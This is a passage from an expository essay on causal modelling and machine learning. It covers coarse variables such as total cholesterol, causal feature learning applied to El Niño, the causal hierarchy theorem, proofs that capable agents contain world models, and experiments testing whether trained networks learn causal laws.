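The objection therefore refutes the claim that causal relations are settings, but not the more modest claim that the causal model an agent builds depends on its hardware, while the model's accuracy depends on the world. Agreement among identical machines does not establish accuracy, because machines with the same faulty detector would all make the same mistake.

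Evans and colleagues think quantum agents may be different. An agent that measured the electric field of light would learn different causal relations from one that counted photons, the particles of light, and they doubt that both sets could fit a reality independent of observers. Whether they are right depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists still dispute. In practice, physicists use both kinds of detector and predict their readings with the same theory.

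### Total cholesterol

Hardware also determines which variables an agent can measure and change separately. Cholesterol is the standard example of what can go wrong when variables are combined. The blood carries it in two main forms, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL). Suppose a person's risk score for heart disease rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. Someone who measures only total cholesterol, the sum of the two, can't predict how the score will change if the total goes up by 10. The score rises by 20 if the increase is all LDL, but falls by 10 if it is all HDL. The score can also change while the total stays the same, since 5 more units of LDL and 5 fewer of HDL raise it by 15.

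Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a change to such a variable ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, each form of cholesterol is either high or low:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

They also assume that 20% of people have high HDL and that 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. A network trained to predict heart disease from total cholesterol would correctly learn this figure. But if a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the patient's chance of the disease is either 10% or 80%, depending on the treatment.

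An experiment might not reveal the problem. A randomised trial of a treatment that raised HDL would show that a medium total was safe, while a trial of one that raised LDL would show that it was dangerous. Spirtes and Scheines point out that neither trial would show that its result depended on how the researchers had changed the total. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), something like this happened when researchers tried to change total cholesterol through diet and their studies seemed to conflict. Predictions about interventions may therefore be correct only for the kind of intervention that someone has tried.

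It may be impossible to draw a correct causal graph that includes total cholesterol. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease correlate, and the available actions change LDL and HDL in various proportions. A graph with no arrow between total cholesterol and heart disease fails to account for the correlation, and an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions for some of the actions. Whether any graph is adequate depends on which actions count as interventions on total cholesterol.

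This example simplifies the medical science. Several drugs that raise HDL have failed to prevent heart attacks, so doctors are now less confident that HDL itself protects the heart.

### When a coarse model is good enough

Whether a combined variable is too coarse depends on the effect being studied. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that the chance of heart disease is 10% with a low total, 80% with a high total and 30% with a medium total, whichever form of cholesterol is high. It no longer matters how a doctor brings the total to medium, so total cholesterol can be treated as a cause of heart disease. It is still a bad variable for predicting another illness in the example, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL.

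The general test compares two ways of predicting the result of an intervention. The first is to work out the intervention's effects in the fine model and then translate the result into coarse terms. The second is to translate the intervention into coarse terms and then use the coarse model to predict the result. If the two predictions match for every intervention under consideration, the coarse model correctly summarises the fine one. In the risk score example, adding 10 units of LDL and adding 10 units of HDL both translate into "raise the total by 10". The coarse model can give only one prediction for that action, but the fine model gives +20 for LDL and −10 for HDL.

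The ideal gas law passes this test well. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, cite it as a model that predicts how a gas will respond to changes in pressure, volume or temperature without specifying the underlying mechanism. Heating the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure consistently, even though the individual molecules move differently each time.

People often have to work with coarse variables. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) says that it is hard to imagine using a causal model of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Average activity in each brain region may be a practical substitute. But if a region contained two groups of neurons with opposite effects, its average would be ambiguous, as total cholesterol is.

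### Finding El Niño without the concept

If good coarse variables exist, a program might be able to find them. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed a method for this called causal feature learning. It puts two detailed states of a cause in the same group if setting the cause to either state would give every possible effect the same probability:

P(y | *do*(x₁)) = P(y | *do*(x₂)) for every y

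The method groups states of the effect together if every setting of the cause makes them equally probable. The result is the coarsest grouping that loses no information about the effects of interventions. In the original cholesterol example, each of the four combinations of HDL and LDL leads to a different risk of heart disease, so the method would keep all four apart. In the modified example, it would merge the two medium combinations and so arrive at total cholesterol without being given that variable.

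*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied a version of the method to the Pacific Ocean. El Niño is a climate pattern, recurring every three to seven years, in which the winds that normally push warm surface water westwards weaken and the eastern Pacific warms. Meteorologists define it by sea temperatures more than 0.5°C above normal in a particular region near the equator. The team gave their program 13,140 maps of wind and as many of sea temperature, each averaged over a week, for a band along the equator between 1979 and 2014. They did not give it the definition of El Niño or the dates of any past El Niño.

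The program first trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map. It then grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions, and grouped temperature maps by how typical each was of the weeks in each wind group. The team asked for four groups of each kind. In one temperature group, about 75% of the maps met the 0.5°C threshold for El Niño. In another, about 85% met the corresponding threshold for La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño. The El Niño group occurred only when winds in the west of the region were unusually westerly, and about a quarter of the time when they were.

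Two checks suggest that the program found these groups because of the relation between wind and temperature. When the team shuffled the maps in time, which destroyed any connection between the two, El Niño and La Niña disappeared from the results. A standard clustering program, which groups maps by their overall similarity, never picked out the two patterns as precisely, even with up to 16 groups.

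Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the result falls short of a causal discovery. Because nobody set the winds experimentally, the program had to use ordinary conditional probabilities, P(y | x), in place of probabilities under intervention. They rely on their theorem that grouping by observed probabilities almost always preserves every causal distinction, though it may add others that make no causal difference. But they had proved this only for systems without feedback, and in the Pacific the winds and the sea temperature affect each other. They suggest testing the groups in a climate simulation, where one can change the winds directly.

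People also made many of the choices. The team chose the region, the two measurements and the number of groups, and decided to compare winds with temperatures in the same week. They could recognise El Niño in the output because meteorologists had already described it. When they allowed more groups, the program divided El Niño into smaller types. Other researchers had already suggested that there are several kinds of El Niño, but the team left open whether the program's types matched those kinds. A useful variable that nobody had thought of would also first appear as an unnamed group.

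Still, the experiment is some evidence that good coarse variables are not just human inventions. Meteorologists and the program arrived at roughly the same category by different methods, though from similar measurements. Chalupka and colleagues also note that if the probabilities were chosen at random, two detailed states would almost never have exactly the same effects. A science that uses coarse variables therefore has to assume that the states it groups together have nearly the same effects, and this will be false for some of the groupings an agent could choose.

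### Why human causal models look as they do

Many groupings may work, but people use only some of them. Lange and Kording explain our preferences by the "human niche", meaning our environment, limitations and goals. When a vase breaks, a physicist could describe the stresses and cracks spreading through a network of countless molecules, but most people would say that the cat knocked it off the shelf. This explanation has one cause and one effect, which suits a creature that can keep only a few things in mind. It also suits a world in which most objects are still most of the time and few affect each other at any moment. And it is useful, because the owner can move the next vase out of the cat's reach.

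Our goals also affect the level of detail. A cyclist planning a route thinks of her bicycle as a vehicle, but when the chain breaks she thinks about links and gears. Lange and Kording add that people build their surroundings to suit their own way of thinking. A light switch, for example, has one obvious effect and can be operated without affecting anything else in the room.

Lange and Kording go further and describe causality as "operational, contextual, and subjective". One of their examples is a collision between two billiard balls. Suppose ball A rolls at 2 metres per second towards ball B, which has the same mass and is at rest. After a head-on collision, A stops and B rolls away at 2 metres per second, and we say that A launched B. But to an observer moving at A's original velocity, A was at rest until B ran into it and launched it. In another example, dominoes stand in a ring. Each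 can knock over either neighbour, so the direction of the arrows in the causal graph depends on which way someone pushes the first domino.

These examples show that our causal stories are selective, but not that the causal facts are subjective. Both observers of the billiard balls would predict the same collision and agree that without B, A would have kept its original velocity. Before anyone touches the ring of dominoes, it is already true that a push to the left would topple it one way and a push to the right the other way. A model with a variable for the direction of the push could represent both facts. Lange and Kording themselves accept that objects share properties regardless of how anyone classifies them.

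Lange and Kording argue from what would be useful to creatures like us and draw support from psychological studies, but such explanations are easier to find than to test. If their account is broadly right, a machine with more memory, other sensors and other goals would have less reason to prefer one cause and one effect. It might do better with models in which hundreds of variables each contribute a little. But Lange and Kording doubt that any agent could do without simplification, because the world contains far more detail than even a very large machine could process. They recommend building human-like habits into machines that work among people, partly to make the machines easier to understand.

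### Disagreement or different parts of one structure

Two hypothetical agents can measure only total cholesterol and the risk score from the earlier example. One can change cholesterol only with a diet that raises LDL, and the other only with a drug that raises HDL. After many trials, the agent with the diet concludes that raising total cholesterol by 10 raises the score by 20, while the agent with the drug concludes that the same increase lowers the score by 10. These conclusions seem to contradict each other, and neither agent's hardware allows it to discover why. Someone who could measure LDL and HDL separately would see that each agent is right about the effect of its own action but wrong to assume that the effect depends on the total.

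Agents with different variables therefore disagree only if they predict different results for the same action, and the action must be described in enough detail to make sure it is the same. If they do disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. If they only have different variables, or use one name for two different actions, their models can describe different parts of the same structure. All the examples here are of this second kind, except the disputed quantum case. Price's creatures with reversed memories differ from us in another way, since they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects.

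There is no general proof that models with different variables are always consistent with each other. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) suggests that, for an interventionist, there may be no single causal structure that exists independently of agents, the way three-dimensional space does. There may instead be many kinds of relation, from collisions between balls to the influence of beliefs on behaviour, that share only the fact that they support interventions. Even so, these relations need not contradict each other. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) leaves to future research the related question of whether different AI models today draw different causal conclusions from the same information.

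A machine with better variables than ours could still share our view of causation. If it could measure and change HDL and LDL separately while we knew only total cholesterol, it would have a finer model of the same bloodstream. Its advice would look inconsistent to us, because it would recommend raising cholesterol in some patients and lowering it in others with the same total. We could still observe that its patients had less heart disease.

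## Mathematical results on what a machine can and must learn about causes

Even a machine with well-chosen variables has to find out which of them affect which. There is a proof that observation alone is almost never enough to determine this, no matter how much data the machine has. But newer proofs show that an agent that performs well enough under many different conditions must have learned something about causes, however its developers trained it.

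### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Suppose that the keeper of a pond records each day whether the pump is on and whether the water is clear. After 100 days the log looks like this:

| | Clear | Murky |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 40 | 10 |
| Pump off | 20 | 30 |

The water was clear on 80% of the days with the pump on and on 40% of the days with it off. The pump may be clearing the water. But it is also possible that the pump has no effect, and that the keeper tends to switch it on when the water is already clear, to keep mud out of the filter. On that explanation, he ran it on two-thirds of the clear days and a quarter of the murky ones. If X is the pump and Y the water, both explanations fit the log perfectly, because a joint probability can be split up in either order:

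P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The two explanations predict different results if someone leaves the pump on every day. The share of clear days would rise from 60% to 80% if the pump clears the water, but would stay at 60% if the keeper was responding to the water. A confounder such as the weather could also produce this log. As with the patients in the treatment example, more records would not show which explanation is right.

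A third variable sometimes helps. In a chain, X → Z → Y, the pump (X) affects the flow of water (Z), and the flow affects how clear the water is (Y). Pump and clarity then correlate, but once the flow is known, the state of the pump doesn't help predict clarity. The reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y, and a graph in which Z is a common cause, X ← Z → Y, produce the same pattern in the data, so observation alone cannot distinguish the three graphs.

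A collider, X → Z ← Y, produces the opposite pattern. Two dice are unrelated, but both affect their total, and anyone who knows the total is 7 can work out one die from the other. So when two variables are unrelated on their own but related once a third is known, the arrows must point into the third. This inference assumes no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel exactly.

In general, observed independences cannot distinguish two graphs that link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders (counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other). If ten variables are linked in a line with no colliders, the data fit ten graphs. If every pair is linked, the data fit 3,628,800 graphs, one for each possible ordering of the variables. Recording more variables can therefore narrow the choice of graphs, if it reveals colliders, or widen it enormously.

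### The causal hierarchy theorem

Situations like the pond's are the rule, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For a causal model M, let L₁(M) be everything it implies about Pearl's level of seeing, L₂(M) everything it implies about doing, and L₃(M) everything it implies about imagining. If M* is the true model, observation would settle every question about interventions only if

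L₁(M) = L₁(M*) implies L₂(M) = L₂(M*), for every model M

Observations determine the effects of interventions only if every model that matches the true model on all observations also matches it on all interventions. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, as restated in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the true models for which this holds have measure zero among all models. The same is true of the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Such models can exist, but a causal model drawn at random has no chance of being one, just as a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.

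The limit on inferring the effects of interventions from observations is even stricter. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, observational probabilities never determine all the interventional ones. Interventional probabilities, however, sometimes do determine all the counterfactual ones. If nothing in a system depends on chance or on circumstances that vary from case to case, then repeating a case with one change shows what would have happened in the original.

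The theorem is about complete sets of answers, and data can still limit a particular answer. In the pond's log, the pump was on for 50 of the 100 days, and 40 of those were clear. If someone had left it on for all 100 days, those 50 days would have been the same, and the other 50 could have been anything from all murky to all clear. The share of clear days would therefore have been between 40% and 90%, and the log alone cannot narrow this range.

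*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information in bits. For one specially constructed family of systems, the gap grows with the square of the number of variables, even with unlimited observational data. This family is a worst case, so the result does not show how large the gap is in ordinary systems.

Choosing coarser variables does not help either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves a version of the theorem for models that summarise a more detailed system. A model that matches the system's observational probabilities is almost never guaranteed to match its interventional ones. This limit also applied to the program that found El Niño. The problem arises in individual cases too. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), deterministic models can agree on a case's whole recorded history and still disagree about what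 an intervention would do.

### What experiments and assumptions add

The pond keeper could settle the matter by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to run the pump. Where nobody can run an experiment, finding the cause requires assumptions. If the pump runs on a random timer, for example, neither the water nor the weather can affect when it runs, so the 80% in the log is also the answer to the question about intervening. For variables measured on a scale, researchers sometimes assume that the effect is a curved function of the cause plus random noise unrelated to the cause. The same kind of model with cause and effect swapped usually can't produce such data, so under this assumption two variables can be enough to tell which one causes the other.

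Assumptions can make up for an unmeasured confounder. Suppose an unknown gene affects both smoking and cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect the tar directly. Researchers can then estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and combine them without identifying the gene. Bareinboim and colleagues present Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out when a graph and observational data together permit such a calculation. Bareinboim (2025) describes the general task as a procedure that takes a question, a set of assumptions and some data, and determines whether these suffice for an answer. Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" summarizes this dependence of causal conclusions on causal assumptions.

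### Causes in data too large for people

In *Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"*, the physicist Yu Wang (2025) writes that AI can find causal links in data with too many dimensions for people to grasp intuitively. His main example is genomics, where programs search millions of variables for pathways from mutations to diseases. He adds that AI can simulate counterfactuals, such as the effect of editing a gene, without a laboratory experiment for each one.

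Wang argues for this claim but does not test it. He reports results from earlier work with colleagues, such as a language model that classified celestial objects from their spectra with 82% accuracy, but these are predictions and so belong to the level of seeing. The causal hierarchy theorem applies regardless of the number of variables. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that a system able to represent only questions at one level cannot reach conclusions at a higher one, however much computing time or data it has.

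Genomics does favour Wang's claim, but this is because of what biologists already know. Parents pass on gene variants largely at random, which comes close to a natural experiment. A disease cannot change the genes a person was born with, so the direction of causation is known in advance. But neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a program may find the right stretch of DNA without finding the variant that affects the disease. Simulated gene edits also depend on prior knowledge, because a simulation gives correct answers about interventions only if its rules are causally correct.

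The contents of a hospital record depend on both the patient's condition and how the hospital orders and records tests. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, such records do not determine the predictive relation between the underlying condition and the outcome at each hospital. They therefore do not determine the condition's causal effect either.

A more defensible version of Wang's claim is that a machine with good experimental data or good assumptions could work with causal models far too large for anyone to hold in mind. The theorem is consistent with this version, but it shows that a large dataset cannot replace experiments and assumptions.

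### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved something weaker than the title, because a device that did the same thing in every situation could count as a "model". Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, prove a result closer to that title in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024).

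The agent makes a decision and receives a score, called utility, that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Before deciding, the agent is told how the environment has changed. The permitted changes are interventions that alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing the value or reversing it. Mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random, are also permitted. The agent's regret, written δ, is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible expected score.

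Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect any environmental variable that matters to the score, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. The second is that no single way of deciding is best in every environment, since an agent that could always do the same thing would not need to know anything. They prove that for almost all such environments, the decisions of an agent with zero regret under every permitted change determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the score, including those the agent never observes.

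The pond can show how the proof works. Suppose an agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether the water is clear. With probability *q* someone forces the pump on, and otherwise they fill the pond with muddy water. The agent knows *q* but not which of the two happened. If *p* is the chance of clear water when the pump is forced on, then guessing "clear" wins with probability *qp* and guessing "murky" wins with probability 1 − *qp*. An agent with no regret therefore switches from "murky" to "clear" at

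*q* = 1 / (2*p*)

If the pump clears the water, *p* is 80% and the agent switches at *q* = 0.625. If the keeper was responding to the water, *p* is 60% and the agent switches at about 0.83. An observer who sees only the guesses can therefore calculate *p* and work out whether the pump clears the water, which they could not learn from the keeper's log. A similar test with the pump forced off would give 40% if the pump clears the water and 60% if it doesn't. For larger systems, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back to their causes by testing each variable while holding the others fixed.

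An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. In the pond, the two guesses differ in expected score by |2*qp* − 1|, so an agent with regret of at most δ can guess wrongly only where this difference is at most δ. The observer's estimate of *p* therefore falls between *p*/(1 + δ) and *p*/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.05, it lies between 76% and 84% if the pump works and between 57% and 63% if it does not, so the observer can still tell whether the pump works. With δ = 0.2, the ranges widen to 67–100% and 50–75%, and an estimate of 70% would fit both. Richens and Everitt prove in general that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal relations are the first to become undetectable as regret rises. They also recovered causal models from the decisions of simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

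"Almost all" allows for exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises the average score can ignore a variable that changes only how widely the score varies.

This result does not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because it concerns what a successful agent has learned, not how it could have learned it. Richens and Everitt draw this connection. A network trained only on the pond's log could not do well in every version of the test, since the log does not show where it should switch. Data from a changed pond could help. If muddy water were poured in every day for a month and the pump then ran less often, that would show that the water affects the pump. Engineers who ask a model to cope with new conditions are therefore often asking it to solve a causal discovery problem.

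They also prove the converse, which was already known for exact models: an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret. They therefore describe the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The theorem does not require the agent to reason. An enormous table listing the right guess for every possible change to the pond would also satisfy it, though someone would have needed causal information to fill in the table.

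### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most agents, including robots and most game-playing programs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that taking action *a* in state *s* has a fixed probability P of leading to state *s′*. They also assume that the agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities.

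A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

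√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot's push opens a door 30% of the time, and we want to learn this figure from the robot without watching it push. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must press one of two buttons to choose its goal. Green means the door must open at most *k* times, and red means it must open more than *k* times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the more likely outcome. The chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore presses red for *k* = 2 and green for *k* = 3. To estimate the figure, we take the smallest *k* for which the robot presses green, subtract a half and divide by the number of pushes, which gives 2.5/10, or 25%. With 100 pushes, the choice changes to green at *k* = 30, and the estimate is 29.5%.

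Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and pressing the button adds one more, so a hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201. For this door, the formula guarantees an error of at most 4.6 percentage points if the agent is perfect, and at most 6.5 points if it succeeds only half as often as it could. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a fairly accurate model. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the maximum error would be about three times the probability itself, so a competent agent might have learned nothing about it.

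An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model in this sense. To open a door with one of two levers, it only needs to know which lever is more likely to work, and it will choose the same one whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind cannot be used to bound any single transition probability. An observer can still learn from them which lever works better, which is a causal fact, though far less than a world model contains.

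They tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training increased from 500 to 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. They had built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, though the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment is therefore evidence that one can extract a model from behaviour, but it does not show that agents built without a model come to have one.

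The recovered model is only partly causal, because it gives the consequences of the agent's own actions but not the causal relations among variables that change in the same step. If pushing a lever changes both the light and the temperature in a room, the agent has to predict both. It doesn't have to know whether the light warms the room, though it would if someone might change the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their agent may be just the first of Woodward's three kinds, which learns only the effects of its own actions.

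### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 proof applies only to agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction for agents with a failure rate below one half. The limit is one half because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. For 100 pushes and a failure rate of 10%, allowing random choices raises the guaranteed error from about 4.8 to about 7.4 percentage points.

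Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, a case Richens and colleagues had left open, and reduces the range of goals an agent must be able to pursue. A goal such as "at most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of results, whereas Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives each. His estimates also become accurate faster as the depth increases.

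The theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do. The 2026 paper also points out that all these earlier results assume the agent is told which task or environment it faces. It studies agents that are not told this and must work out their situation from experience, so any world model has to be in their memory.

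### What the theorems leave open

In all these proofs, somebody has already divided the world into variables or states. Richens and Everitt assume a list of variables that includes every common cause. They are right that such a list always exists, but the observer has to know it to describe the interventions. Likewise, an observer needs the concept of a door to ask the robot about the door. If a machine's success depended on a variable that no person had thought of, these procedures could not identify it. An observer who knew only about total cholesterol would get probabilities stated in terms of total cholesterol, even if the machine distinguished LDL from HDL.

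The theorems also assume a very capable agent. A yes-or-no variable allows four of the permitted changes: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or reverse it. Twenty such variables allow about a trillion combinations, before counting mixtures, so no one could check a real system against the full condition. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish which part. A high score on a set of tests is therefore some evidence of causal knowledge, but the theorems do not make it proof.

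Richens and colleagues note that an agent's choices may also understate what it has learned, because it may plan badly with a good world model. They add that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

Richens and Everitt hope that this work will narrow the gap between what machines can do and what people understand. They write that "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. Their proofs give good support for the claim that a model can be extracted, but much less for the claim that it is interpretable. In the experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the full model is a table of 2,000 probabilities. A system with 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states, and its table would be far larger. A person could look up any entry and act on it without knowing why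 it has that value. The whole table may have a short description, as the gas law summarizes what countless molecules do together, but the theorems do not guarantee that one exists or that people could find it.

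## Laboratory tests of causal understanding in trained models

The theorems describe ideal agents, and no trained network fully meets their conditions. Only experiments can show what a particular network has learned about causes, and researchers disagree about what to look for. Suppose a program has studied the pond with the pump. Some would credit it with causal understanding if it correctly predicted how leaving the pump on all week would affect the water, or whether yesterday's clear water would have been murky with the pump off. Others would want its predictions to stay accurate after the keeper fitted a stronger pump. A researcher might look inside the program for a record of the water's flow, and check that altering this record changed the predictions in the right way. Others would require that the program be able to learn by acting, in this case by switching the pump on and off and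 watching the water. A teacher would probably ask it to explain how the pump clears the water.

People can also meet some of these criteria and fail others. A keeper may run the pump well for years with a wrong idea of why it works, and a visitor who can recite the right explanation may still ruin the pond.

### Organisms and machines

Veloz (2025) argues in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* that comparing people's answers with machines' answers misses a deeper difference. A living thing continually rebuilds its own parts. When a bacterium swims towards food, the chemical reactions that steer it are among those that keep it alive, so on this view its grasp of cause and effect and its survival are one process. A neural network's goal, by contrast, is chosen by its designers, and its hardware stays the same while its weights change. Veloz adds that the network uses the same energy whether it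 is learning a causal relation or a spurious correlation. If it learns from medical records that hospital beds are associated with deaths, nothing happens to it. He concludes that machines would need self-maintaining bodies to have the biological kind of causal understanding.

This helps to explain why training for prediction gives a network no reason of its own to separate causes from correlations. An animal that confuses the two may die, but survival does not guarantee causal accuracy. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they cannot digest, because these resemble ones they can. If a program predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, the prediction is right or wrong regardless of who set the program's goal. Veloz's criterion is about whether causal knowledge matters to the system that has it, so a machine could fail it and still track causal relations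 that no person knows.

### Answers that a parrot could give

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text, and much of that text consists of statements about causes. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that this is why such models often answer causal questions correctly. A model trained on thousands of statements that smoking causes cancer can repeat the claim without being able to work it out. If that is all language models do, they cannot identify a cause that nobody has written about.

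Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests in 2023 that reduce how much a model can rely on memory. CLadder contains questions about all three of Pearl's levels, some with invented variables, and a formal causal model supplies the correct answers. The earlier example of a treatment that looks harmful would make a good CLadder question. In Corr2Cause, the model is told which variables correlate and which do not, and must decide whether a causal claim follows. It might have to recognise a collider, for example.

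Language models of that time did little better than guessing on Corr2Cause. Extra training on similar problems helped, but much of the improvement vanished when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the problems. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these results do not measure what language models can do now.

AI科技评论's *清华 AI4S 新突破* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, describes SRHarness, software from Tsinghua University that helps a language model search for the formula behind a set of data. The system recovered 93.69% of the formulas when given the scientific context and the names of the variables, and 72.97% without them. An older system, SR-Scientist, fell from 62.16% to 39.64%. These figures, which come from the developers, suggest that recognising the problem accounts for some of the success but not most of it, at least for SRHarness. But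 a formula that fits the data need not be causal, so other tests are also needed to judge whether models merely parrot their training data.

### The orbit experiment

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would learn anything like Newton's law.

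The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each record. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from always repeating the last known position.

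To find out what these predictions were based on, the team used what they call an inductive bias probe. A network that is given only a few examples of a new task must predict the rest, and its predictions depend on which cases it treats as alike. In Newton's theory, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and determines how they will move. If a network has learned to represent orbits by this state, and a new task gives the value 5 to one orbit, the network should predict a value near 5 for another orbit in almost the same state.

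The team created 100 small tasks of 100 examples each, using a different simple formula for each task to calculate the correct values from the Newtonian state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task and compared its predictions for new orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. The network often predicted similar values for orbits in very different states and different values for orbits in nearly the same state.

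Next they trained the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The search produced a different formula for each of five random samples. One was

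F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

in which distance does not matter at all. Another was F ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When the team applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because the oracle was told the planet's mass. The network could not have worked it out from the recorded positions, since a light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the network two true forces from each test system, after which only the distance varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths show which is heavier. The search again found a wrong law, with the force proportional to *m*₁/exp(*r*).

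Some data fit more than one physical law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) compares inverse-square attraction with a pull that grows in proportion to distance, as in an ideal spring. If a planet moves in a circle, its distance never changes, so either law can account for its motion. Even an endless, error-free recording of that orbit would fit both. If someone moved the planet to twice the distance, the inverse-square pull would fall to a quarter and the spring-like pull would double, so the two predictions would differ by a factor of eight. The transformer's data did not have this limitation, because they covered elliptical orbits of many sizes. But nothing disturbed those orbits, so a network could succeed at its training task without representing force.

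*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure is still unclear. It does not seem to be a limit of neural networks in general, since Vafa's team cite a 2023 experiment in which a network recovered the law of gravity, although Lemos and colleagues had supplied part of the answer by building Newton's laws of motion into it.

The team also tried three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a smaller version of the task. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, along with the force at ten of them, but no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law on request, so they knew the law but failed to apply it. The trial used only five solar systems and unlabelled numbers, so it cannot show whether the models were unable to use the law or did not realise it was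 relevant.

### Altering a network's internal board

Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

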